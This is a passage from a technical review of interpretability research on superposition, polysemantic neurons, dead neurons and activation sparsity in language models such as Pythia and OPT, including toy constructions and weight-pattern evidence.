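Other recent work supports treating MLP neurons as meaningful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. But this doesn't show that the neurons were monosemantic, because a neuron can be important for one task and still respond to unrelated things elsewhere.

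### Why layer 0 cannot detect word pairs

The examples begin in layer 1 because Pythia's first MLP has no access to earlier tokens. Pythia uses parallel attention, so the attention and MLP in each layer both receive the residual stream from the start of that layer. In layer 0, the stream at each position contains only the current token, so the MLP cannot distinguish "social security" from "national security". In many other transformers, attention runs before the MLP, so even the first MLP can detect that "social" came before "security".

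Layer 0 neurons could still be polysemantic by responding to several unrelated tokens. The word-pair experiment just can't detect it.

Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, which makes its first layer harder to compare with those of other models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) notes that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformers are often extremely polysemantic. Responses to word pairs could explain some of this polysemanticity in a model that runs attention first, but not in Pythia. The paper also notes that the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth in InceptionV1, an image classifier, so early layers may not be the most polysemantic in every kind of network.

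Unlike with word pairs, probes needed many neurons to reliably detect features of single tokens, such as particular prefixes and suffixes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need dedicated neurons for these features because the token's original vector already contains them.

### Superposition or simpler parts

A probe that needs several neurons may have found a compound of simpler features instead of superposition.

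A model could represent "athlete" as a union of separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. A researcher can recognise a union because only one of its neurons activates for a typical athlete. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athletes, but on a wider range of text, most of them responded to anything connected with the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to text about Canada.

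The other possibility is a composition of separate features, such as "living female footballer", which combines three. All the neurons activate together in a composition, just as they would in superposition, so checking which ones are active at the same time doesn't distinguish the two.

The three "social security" neurons activate together, which rules out a simple union. If they formed a composition, we would expect each to have a recognisable meaning of its own, such as government benefits. A composition is unlikely because the neurons also respond to unrelated phrases. Their activations on wider text are therefore stronger evidence of superposition than the probe's higher score with more neurons.

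If two neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe may ignore one of them, so the number of neurons in a successful probe, k, only shows how many are enough for a classifier. The model may spread a phrase over many more neurons to reduce interference. Probing also doesn't show that later layers use the sum of the three neurons as the probe does.

### From a few early layers to a claim about depth

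The detailed examples of word pairs all come from early layers. For the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues concentrated on neurons that detect whole kinds of text, such as French. Comparing the two groups changes the kind of feature as well as the depth, and a neuron selected because it detects French may not be typical of its layer. A fairer comparison would take random neurons from every layer and search the same text for unrelated features. The claim that early layers contain much more superposition depends on a pattern in the neurons' weights rather than on these examples.

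All seven models also belong to one family and were trained on the same data. Gurnee and colleagues think their results are unlikely to depend on details of Pythia, but they don't rule it out.

They used an early release, which the developers replaced on March 31, 2023. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that, for the new version, the developers changed the batch size for three of the model sizes and the learning-rate schedule for the two largest. The developers repeated their experiments on the new models and found no significant differences, but those experiments concerned topics such as gender bias and memorisation. A researcher examining neuron 111 should use the archived early release, because neuron 111 in the retrained model may detect something else.

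The original Pythia family has only one training run per model size, so it can't show how much the results depend on the random starting weights or the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine runs per size that vary both, but only for the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Researchers could now repeat the word-pair search on these models to see whether the early layers mix phrases to a similar degree in every run.

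## Why word pairs can share neurons, and the weight pattern this predicts

Gurnee and colleagues base their claim that early layers contain much more superposition on a pattern in the models' weights. They argue that word pairs can share neurons with little loss, and that this sharing should come with large input weights and strongly negative biases (the learned offsets in b). In all seven models, they found this pattern mainly in the early layers.

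### Two kinds of interference

Suppose features A and B have directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.3. A reading along A's direction then gives 0 when neither feature is present, 0.3 when only B is, 1 when only A is, and 1.3 when both are.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two problems. One, alternating interference, occurs when only one of the features is present, so the model has to tell a reading of 1 from a reading of 0.3. A threshold solves this. If a neuron subtracts 0.3, replaces negative results with zero and divides by 0.7, 0.3 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1.

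Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present. The same neuron turns an input of 1.3 into an output of 1.43, although A is no stronger than before. The neuron should give the same output for inputs of 1 and 1.3 and zero for 0.3, but a single ReLU or GELU can't do this because its output keeps rising with its input.

Simultaneous interference is much less of a problem for rare features. If two independent features each occur with probability p, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p) and both are present with probability p². When p falls from 10% to 1%, the probability that exactly one is present falls from 18% to about 2%, while the probability that both are present falls from 1% to 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature also shrinks in proportion to p, so alternating interference stays about as important relative to that benefit, while simultaneous interference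 becomes negligible. This could explain why toy models put more features into superposition as they become rarer.

The argument assumes that the model can remove alternating interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that when features are read purely linearly, one active feature is enough to cause errors in the others. Errors become as rare as p² only if a nonlinearity removes the errors that single features cause.

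### What makes word pairs easy to pack

Exactly one two-token sequence ends at any given token. If the last two words are "social security", they can't also be "prime factors". Two word pairs are therefore never present at the same token, so they can't interfere with each other simultaneously.

Possible word pairs also far outnumber neurons. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, while a layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but the model could still benefit from detecting more phrases than it has neurons.

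Phrases exclude each other only when they have the same length. At the last word of "social security number", the pair "security number" and the three-word phrase are both present. A neuron could also combine a word pair with a different kind of feature, such as legal text, and the two can easily occur together.

Word pairs are also binary, meaning each is either present or absent. Continuous features, such as the height of an object, are harder to pack. If features A and B share a neuron, a reading of 0.3 could come from A at strength 0.3 or from B at full strength. Gurnee and colleagues note that toy models with continuous features tended to fit no more than five into two dimensions, and with significant interference. Toy models that memorised binary examples fit in many more with little loss. But those examples were also mutually exclusive, so the comparison doesn't show which property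 helped.

A neuron can detect a word pair with a sharp threshold. For example, it might activate only if "social" and "security" are both present. Its weakest activation with the phrase is then clearly higher than its strongest activation with only one of the words.

Whether a text is French is also a yes-or-no question, but a model may have to add up many small clues to answer it. An English text with several French names would fall in between. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may treat such features more like continuous probabilities, which would make them harder to store in superposition. If so, broad context features should have neurons of their own more often than word pairs do.

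### Packing features onto a circle

Gurnee and colleagues give an idealised example in which any number of mutually exclusive features fit into two dimensions without error. The example resembles constructions in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

The input x is a one-hot vector, a list of n numbers in which the present feature is 1 and all others are 0. A matrix W with n rows and two columns assigns each feature a point in the plane. The aim is to choose W and b so that

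x = ReLU(W Wᵀ x + b)

When one feature is present, Wᵀx is that feature's point. Multiplying this point by W gives its dot product with every feature's point. The bias and the ReLU must then recover the original list from these n dot products.

Place the points at equal distances around a circle of radius α. The points of features i and j are then separated by an angle of 2π|i − j|/n, and their dot product is α² cos(2π|i − j|/n). The present feature gives a reading of α². The largest wrong readings come from its two neighbours on the circle and equal α² cos(2π/n). The bias has to bring the correct reading to 1 and the neighbours' readings to 0:

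α² + b = 1

α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

and the second equation gives b = −α² cos(2π/n). Features further around the circle have even smaller readings, so the ReLU turns them into 0 as well.

With five features, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and the equations give α² ≈ 1.45 and b ≈ −0.45. The correct feature's reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, its neighbours' readings are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the remaining two are −1.17 − 0.45 = −1.62, which becomes 0. With 20 features, neighbours are 18 degrees apart. Before the bias is added, the correct feature's reading is about 20.4 and its neighbours' readings are about 19.4, so the bias has to cancel almost all of the correct feature's reading.

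| Features (n) | α² | Norm (α) | Bias (b) | Bias × norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 5.24 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.7 |
| 20 | 20.43 | 4.52 | −19.43 | −87.8 |

Gurnee and colleagues use the quantity in the last column as a sign of superposition. Their formula for it, cos(2π/n)/(cos(2π/n) − 1), gives only the bias and omits a factor of α. With that factor restored, the quantity still falls steadily as n grows, roughly in proportion to −n³ for large n.

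The construction fails if the features aren't mutually exclusive. If features 1 and 3 out of five are both present, the output for each is 1.45 − 1.17 − 0.45, which is negative and becomes 0. The output for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45. The output therefore includes feature 2, which was absent from the input, and omits features 1 and 3.

It also fails if the features aren't binary. With 20 features, lowering the present feature's strength from 1 to 0.95 makes the feature disappear from the output. Raising the strength to 1.05 doubles the feature's output to about 2 and gives each neighbour an output of almost 1. With only five features, the same changes cause errors of less than 0.1.

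### The pattern in Pythia's weights

Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the norm of the input weights by the bias for every neuron in the seven Pythia models. Neurons in the early layers, unlike those in the other layers, had large norms and large negative biases.

From this pattern and the toy models, Gurnee and colleagues infer that the first 25% of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the others. That is four layers of the 16-layer model, eight of the 32-layer models, and one and a half of the smallest model's six. In the paper they write that the evidence suggests this, but in a version on a discussion forum they write that they "conclude" it.

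The more cautious wording is better supported. The circle construction has n ReLU units for n features, and each unit activates for exactly one feature. The units are therefore monosemantic, even though the features overlap in the two-dimensional input space, which corresponds to the residual stream. Large norms and negative biases would then be signs of neurons that pick out single features from a residual stream in which many features overlap.

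Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the construction describes superposition in the residual stream, not in neurons. They expect the same method of removing interference to work when there are fewer neurons than features. They also think it plausible that a layer that reads from a more crowded stream has more superposition in its neurons. Both assumptions are reasonable, but examining the weights doesn't test either of them.

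The prediction of large weights also depends on the nonlinearity. With a ReLU, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, but makes the product of norm and bias four times as large. The circle construction prevents this rescaling by using the same matrix to store and read the features. If a later matrix could amplify the result, a circle of radius 1 and a bias of about −0.95 would be enough for 20 features, giving an output of about 0.05 for the correct feature and 0 for all others.

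Pythia's use of GELU is a better reason to expect large weights. GELU is smooth around zero, so it separates two inputs cleanly only if they are far apart. On the circle of radius 1, the correct feature would produce an output of about 0.03, while a feature two places away would produce about −0.06. Larger weights would move these inputs farther apart until GELU behaved almost like a ReLU.

### Constructions in which neurons are shared

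A later theoretical paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), describes how a layer could detect more combinations of features than it has neurons. It considers a layer that has to detect every pair among m features. This is close to the word-pair problem, since "social security" is present when the previous word is "social" and the current word is "security".

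In this construction, each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1. It activates if at least two features in its subset are present. A later layer detects a particular pair of features by averaging the neurons connected to both.

Suppose each neuron is connected to a random tenth of all possible previous words and a random tenth of all possible current words. The neurons connected to both "social" and "security" all activate on "social security". About a tenth of them also activate on "national security", because they are also connected to "national", and about a hundredth activate on "prime factors". Each neuron is highly polysemantic, but their average activation is 1 for "social security", about 0.1 for a phrase that shares a word with it and about 0.01 for an unrelated phrase. The three neurons whose sum detected "social security" in Pythia seem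 to work similarly.

This construction gives some support for using weights as a sign of shared neurons. If the input features have separate, perpendicular directions, a neuron that detects only one word pair has two input weights of 1, so its norm is about 1.4. A neuron connected to 50 previous words and 50 current words detects 2,500 pairs and has a norm of 10. The bias is −1 in both cases, so the product of norm and bias goes from −1.4 to −10. But only the norm changes with the number of pairs here, while on the circle the bias grows faster than the norm. A measurement that multiplies the two can't distinguish these cases, so reporting the norm and bias separately would be more informative.

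Hänni and colleagues show that the number of neurons needed to detect all pairs of m features grows roughly as m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, which form about 500,000 pairs, m^(2/3) is only 100. But the logarithmic factors can be enormous at realistic sizes. For a version with separate input directions, Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor log⁸ m is about 25 billion when m is one million. Shared detection is therefore possible in principle, but the result doesn't establish how many word pairs a layer of 8,192 neurons can handle.

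There is also an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that for a broad class of problems, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Ignoring constant factors, that is about five million features for 8,192 neurons. A network can store far more features than it can compute, since the number that fit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues explain that the limit applies to a network design that must be able to solve every problem in a family, and that a network for one particular problem may need fewer neurons. The limit is therefore not an estimate of how many phrases a trained layer detects.

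None of these proofs show that training would find such a solution. Small trained networks give mixed results:

- In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without sharing, each feature would need two neurons. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, until all of them were.
- Shi and colleagues describe a network by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim with 50 neurons and 100 features, trained to apply a ReLU to each feature. With the usual squared error, it computed half of the features and ignored the rest. With an error raised to the fourth power, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, it used five to seven neurons per feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

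Sharing therefore depends on the task and on how training weighs errors, as well as on how rare the features are.

In theoretical work, Hänni and colleagues found that even suitable random layers contain enough information to detect all pairs of features from the right combination of many neurons' outputs. A probe that succeeds with many neurons may therefore have found something that training didn't create. This is less likely to explain the single neurons in Pythia that detect a phrase almost perfectly.

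### The same weights in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran the closest later test of the weight pattern. They compared models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, they looked for neurons whose activations closely matched those of a neuron in each of the other models. Between 1% and 5% of neurons met this criterion, and they called these universal.

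In two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, universal neurons usually had larger weight norms and more negative biases than other neurons in the same layer. They were usually inactive but occasionally had very high activations, as we would expect if each detected one specific feature, and most had a clear interpretation. So within a layer, this weight pattern, supposedly a sign of superposition, was common among neurons that looked monosemantic.

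This doesn't refute the claim about early layers, because the comparison ranked neurons only against others in the same layer. It can't show whether early layers have larger norms or more negative biases than later ones. The paper also breaks down the norms by layer for one GPT-2 medium model, but these norms combine input and output weights, and the breakdown leaves out the bias. Although most universal neurons have this pattern, most neurons with the pattern may not be universal, because universal neurons are such a small share of the total.

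But it does suggest another explanation for the pattern. The most common kind of universal neuron activated for a single token, and these neurons were mostly in the first two layers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) also reports many token-detecting neurons in larger OPT models, starting in the first layer. A layer with many such neurons could have large norms and negative biases even if few of its neurons mixed unrelated features.

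Gurnee and colleagues found that several universal neurons often detected the same token, but that few of these neurons had nearly identical weights. One of their explanations is that the neurons all detect the same common feature, but each also detects different rare features. If that is right, some neurons that look monosemantic are polysemantic.

Large norms can also have less interesting causes. Most of the largest-norm neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined in GPT-2 medium activated for the beginning-of-text marker. The early layers also aren't uniform. Neurons that were active very often were mostly in the first quarter of the layers, and these neurons can't have high thresholds.

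A neuron's threshold can also depend on its input weights, not only on its bias b. *JoMA* (2023), a mathematical analysis of how transformers learn, derives a negative bias that forms within the input weights of a neuron with no separate bias. This negative bias lets one neuron respond to several unrelated patterns if their directions are perpendicular. In one of the small Pythia models, for example, the same neuron activated on "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics". Layers could therefore have different thresholds even if their values of b are similar.

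The scaling inside layer normalisation causes a similar problem. It multiplies each coordinate of the stream by a learned number before the stream enters the MLP, so a layer can get the same result from small weights and large multipliers or the reverse. In the 2024 experiment, Gurnee and colleagues combined these multipliers with the input weights before measuring anything. Without this step, a difference in multipliers between layers could look like a difference in norms.

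### Why packing might depend on depth

Even if word pairs share neurons, the packing argument explains a depth trend only if early layers detect more pairs than later layers do. Some independent evidence suggests they do. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites several findings that early layers merge tokens into larger units, including one that models combine "Beats" and "Music" into a single subject.

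But late layers also have mutually exclusive features. Exactly one token comes next in a text, so features such as "the next token is *rag*" exclude one another, and late layers have thousands of them. These features are less binary than word pairs because a model's prediction is a set of probabilities, but mutual exclusivity still doesn't obviously explain why packing should decline after the first quarter of the layers.

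Early neurons could also be polysemantic for reasons other than a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on small networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. At the start of training, several features sometimes shared a neuron by chance, and the penalty that encouraged sparse activations kept them there. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model arises this way.

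The MLP neurons in Pythia's layer 0 receive only the current token as input, which allows a partial check. If they have large weight norms and negative biases, word pairs can't be the reason. Packing could still be the cause, because single tokens are also binary and mutually exclusive.

A more direct test would compare neurons within one early layer. If packing causes the weight pattern, the neurons with the most negative products of norm and bias should respond to the largest number of unrelated phrases. If those neurons mostly detect single tokens instead, the pattern would be evidence of specialised neurons in the early layers.

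## Unused and single-token neurons in the early layers of OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found that many neurons in the first half of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, never activated on 20 million tokens of varied text. Many of the early neurons that did activate responded to only a few tokens. The unused neurons are surprising if early layers have more features than neurons, because we would then expect those layers to use all their neurons.

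### Dead neurons by layer

Voita and colleagues studied eight OPT models, with 125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion and 66 billion parameters. All eight use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero. They call a neuron dead if its activation is zero at every token in their sample. The sample included Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, computer code, mathematics problems, European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange.

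In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, which is more than 25,000 of a layer's 36,864 neurons. The paper shows the other layers and models only in a plot, but it reports that the dead neurons were all in the first half of the network and that larger models had more of them. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the live ones also activated least often.

The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, with no dead neurons. It applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP block, while the other seven models apply it before.

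### Neurons for single tokens

For each live neuron in the first half of the layers, Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens it takes to cover at least 95% of its activations. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial proportion of these neurons.

A neuron like this may still be inactive for most occurrences of its tokens. For example, one token is enough to cover the activations of a neuron that activates on "school" only after "high", but that neuron detects a phrase. The researchers used the term "token detector" only for neurons that also activate at least 95% of the time when their tokens appear. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons.

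Most token detectors respond to variants of one word. A neuron in layer 10, for instance, detects "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", so it looks monosemantic by the definitions used so far. But the test ignores up to 5% of a neuron's activations, so it can miss rare features. If a neuron activated 9,600 times on "school" and 20 times on each of 20 unrelated names, "school" would account for 96% of its activations and the neuron would pass.

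Each layer of the largest model detected at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it did not. Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens. The number of three-token sequences with a detector rose sharply at 30 billion parameters. Large OPT models therefore seem to have specialised neurons for some short phrases, whereas the Pythia experiments found phrases that share neurons. The comparison is loose because a three-token detector could respond to as many as 50 different sequences.

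Voita and colleagues also used Geva and colleagues' calculation to see how the detectors' values affect next-token scores. The "school" neuron raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", which could come next, and lowers the score of "school" itself. More than 80% of token detectors have values that point away from the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes information about the current token as it predicts the next one. Their evidence is the direction of the weights, which doesn't show how much the removal affects the final prediction. Newer models also have neurons that remove the information that activates them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls these depletion neurons.

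### Neurons for positions

Some OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text and largely ignore its content. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

T is the number of positions (2,048 here), fₚ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the average of fₚ over all positions. If the neuron is equally active at every position, every logarithm is zero, so I is zero. If the neuron is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second, I is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers counted neurons with I above 0.05 as positional.

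This cutoff misses some neurons that depend entirely on position. A neuron active only at the first ten positions scores about 0.03, even though neurons active only at the start of a text prompted the search.

In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons switch on and off at regular intervals, and their active ranges together cover every position. Oscillating neurons like these were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. They also form slowly. In a 125-million-parameter model that the researchers trained themselves, they had still not appeared after 150,000 batches but had by 300,000.

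Positional neurons are easy to mistake for polysemantic ones because the passages that activate them share only the position of the active token, which a researcher can't see from short snippets.

### The spare-capacity objection

Dead neurons don't show that early layers have fewer features than neurons. A layer of the largest model with 70% dead neurons still has about 11,000 live ones, and the number of phrases worth detecting could easily be higher. If anything, dead neurons should make the live ones more polysemantic. If the layer represents the same features and uses the same number of neurons for each, losing 70% of its neurons more than triples the average number of features per live neuron.

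Features that share neurons interfere with each other, so a model with unused neurons should be able to do better by moving some features onto them. A shortage of neurons is therefore a less convincing explanation for polysemanticity in early layers, at least in OPT. But the evidence for sharing comes from Pythia, and features in OPT's early layers may share neurons less.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have few features relative to their neurons. Early features are mostly discrete, such as words and short phrases, and the researchers think there are few enough for some to have dedicated neurons. Later layers represent finer differences in meaning, which are too numerous for dedicated neurons. This would explain why larger models, which have more neurons to spare, also have more dead ones.

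The unused neurons in OPT's early layers conflict with the n-gram packing argument, which starts from the enormous number of possible phrases. These neurons go unused even though most single tokens have no detector. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the largest model has detectors for only about a fifth of them. The other tokens may not need detectors, as Gurnee and colleagues suggested for single-token features in Pythia, so we can't infer how many features are useful from how many are possible.

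### Testing for spare capacity

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tested the idea of spare capacity on small models. Their main model has six layers of 32,768 neurons, almost as many per layer as the largest OPT model. They measured how many neurons were active at a typical token and how many were active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives the average share of tokens at which a neuron in use is active:

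| Layer | Active at a typical token | Active at least once in the batch | Average activity of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

As in OPT, most dead neurons are in the early layers, although here they are concentrated in the first. In OPT, live neurons activated least often in the layers with the most dead neurons, whereas here the first layer's live neurons activate most often by far. A neuron that is active on 31% of tokens can't be a detector for one word, so it must respond to something very broad or to many different things. Layers with a large share of dead neurons can therefore have very different kinds of live neurons.

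To test whether the unused neurons were surplus, Wild and Anderson trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had ended up using. In this run, the first model had used 7,455 of the 32,768 neurons in its first layer, or 23%. The new model used only 1,364 of the 7,455 in its own first layer, or 18%, though it should have used nearly all of them if the layer needed about that many. The other layers also used about the same fraction as before, and the new model performed substantially worse. This is evidence against treating the number of neurons a layer uses as the number it needs. Because the researchers narrowed all the layers at once, we can't tell how much of the drop in performance came from narrowing the first.

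### Neurons that training switches off

Wild and Anderson's results suggest that training causes many neurons to become unused. At the start of training, 97% of the first layer's neurons were active at least once in a batch, but 84% of the layer's neurons later switched off. Few did so during the first 8,000 steps, which included the highest learning rates, and many did soon afterwards. Wild and Anderson argue that random accidents, where one bad update pushes a neuron below zero permanently, would not produce this timing.

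The peak learning rate also made a large difference. The first layer used 37% of its neurons at a rate of 0.001, 13% at 0.003 and 20% at 0.005. The text and the architecture were the same in all these runs, so the number of features in the text can't explain the difference.

Once the unused neurons had switched off, keeping them off made no measurable difference to accuracy. At step 50,000 of a million, the researchers forced every neuron that was inactive in one batch to stay at zero. This affected about 30% of the model's neurons. Removing the same number at random ruined performance.

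A neuron that uses ReLU can easily stop learning. Training adjusts a neuron's weights according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in the neuron's input would affect the error. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so the gradient there is zero. If a neuron's input is negative at every token, its weights stop learning, although it can recover if earlier layers change its input. GELU, which Pythia and GPT-2 use, is not flat just below zero, so a neuron with inputs in that range can keep learning.

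Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, found indirect evidence that ReLU's zero gradient hurts performance. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters using either ReLU or SiLU, a smooth function similar to GELU. Validation loss was 2.161 with ReLU and 2.122 with SiLU. A third model used one of the two functions at random for negative inputs, then switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training. Its loss was 2.138, so it closed more than half of the gap even though it ended up as a ReLU model. If the zero gradient keeps neurons stuck, a model may have unused neurons that would have improved it.

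But ReLU alone doesn't produce dead neurons. OPT's 350-million-parameter model uses ReLU and has none. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) examined T5-Base, another ReLU model, on 409,600 token positions. Every neuron in the first layer of its encoder, the part that reads the input, activated at least occasionally, and the other layers looked similar. T5-Base has 3,072 neurons per layer, far fewer than the largest OPT models, and Wild and Anderson found that narrower layers use a larger fraction of their neurons. None of these experiments compares dead neurons by layer in two models that differ only in whether they use ReLU or GELU.

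### Neurons too rare to catch

Some of the neurons that Voita and colleagues counted as dead may respond to things that didn't occur in their sample. A neuron that activates once in 20 million tokens on average has about a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of that size, but it would activate about 9,000 times over OPT's 180 billion training tokens. A neuron is even more likely to stay inactive if it responds to a language or type of document that the sample lacks.

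Voita and colleagues accept this possibility and argue that it would support their view, because such neurons would be dedicated to specific concepts. It would also weaken the spare-capacity objection, since these neurons wouldn't be spare. But rare features cause the least interference when they share neurons, so it would be strange if tens of thousands of neurons were dedicated to them while more common phrases shared neurons. Running the same models on a much larger and more varied sample would test this directly, but the OPT paper doesn't do this.

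### Activation sparsity in newer models

Most current language models use gated MLPs, where each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

a = σ(g) × u

Here g and u are dot products of the stream with two different sets of input weights, and σ is usually SiLU or GELU. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that the activations of a neuron in Gemma 3 4B were sharply concentrated around zero but sometimes strongly positive or negative. They are almost never exactly zero, so dead neurons have no natural definition, and any count of them depends on the chosen threshold.

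Researchers more often measure activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are inactive at a typical token. This is different from the share of dead neurons. If every neuron in a layer is active at a different 3% of tokens, the layer is 97% sparse but has no dead neurons.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured sparsity without relying on exact zeros. They set the smallest activations to zero and checked how many they could remove while keeping 99% of a model's accuracy. They could generally remove more from larger models, as in OPT, but the trend with depth was different. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average share they could remove was fairly stable across layers. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by refining a whole passage in several steps, the share was highest in the early and late layers and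 slightly lower in the middle.

In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with ReLU as σ, which brings back exact zeros, and penalized large activations to make the models sparser. In a model with 28 layers of 5,632 neurons, fewer than 30 neurons per layer were active at a typical token. Activity was lowest in the first two layers and peaked within the first half of the network. Low activity was therefore limited to the very beginning, whereas in OPT it extended through much of the first half.

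On average across all layers, more than 30% of this model's neurons were dead, but this figure doesn't show whether they were concentrated in the early layers. Cetin and colleagues also tried to revive the dead neurons by moving their gate weights a tenth of the way towards new random values after every training step. This removed almost all the dead neurons, but the model's loss stayed essentially the same (2.298 against 2.297), as did the number of neurons active at a typical token. The penalty may partly explain why reviving them made so little difference, because it discourages the model from using them.

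A few recent models use a squared ReLU without a gate, which also produces exact zeros. One is Nemotron-H-8B, where *BitSparse* (2026) measured an average activation sparsity of 92.7%. Researchers could repeat the OPT count on such a model without choosing a threshold.

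## Neurons dedicated to languages and text types in the middle layers

Some neurons in the Pythia models are active throughout one kind of text, such as French, Go code or patent documents, and almost nowhere else. Gurnee and colleagues call them context neurons and report that they lie "predominantly in middle layers". If so, neurons in middle layers may mix fewer features than the early-layer neurons that respond to many unrelated word pairs.

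### Probes on whole passages

The language of a text is a property of the whole passage, and researchers can't know in advance which tokens will activate a French neuron. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activation over passages of up to 512 tokens and trained sparse probes on the averages. For a word pair, a probe can instead use the activations at the pair's last token.

The probes covered three groups of nine features: natural languages from European Parliament proceedings, programming languages from GitHub files, and document sources from the Pile, such as Wikipedia, US patents and emails from the company Enron. Each probe had to distinguish one language or source from the other eight in its group.

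The parliamentary passages are all similar in style and topic, so a neuron with a high score for French could be responding to French political speeches rather than to French in general. Code files often begin with a licence notice in ordinary English, so the researchers skipped the first 50 tokens of each file. HTML and XML files, which can contain a lot of plain text throughout, had the lowest accuracy.

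Averaging also hides which tokens activate a neuron. A neuron that responds only to French nouns and one that responds to every French word both have a higher average activation on French text. To tell them apart, the researchers recorded the activations of the best neurons at every token.

### The French, Go and German neurons

For each token, Gurnee and colleagues compared a neuron's activation inside and outside the neuron's context. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the one-billion-parameter model (1B.L6.N3108) activates on it only in Go code. This suggests that context neurons help the model distinguish uses of the same token.

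The researchers then set individual neurons to zero and measured the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing just one of about 12,000 neurons raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. If the loss was 3 before, it rose to 3.24, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by about a fifth. Removing a context neuron hardly changed the loss in other contexts.

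In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The paper doesn't specify whether this figure is for French, and its examples of context neurons from the largest model respond to document sources. The contrast between 8% and 0.2% may reflect the type of context as well as the size of the model. A larger model could also have several neurons that carry the same information, so removing one would raise the loss less.

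Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a German neuron in the smallest model (neuron 669 in layer 3). Their probe reached an F1 score of 0.97 using individual activation values, 10,000 from German text and 10,000 from English, so the score didn't depend on averaging over passages. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

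Part of this increase came from the neuron's direct effect on the next-token scores. To isolate this effect, Quirke and colleagues removed the neuron but held the activations in all later layers at their original values. They found that the neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens and barely affects those of common English ones.

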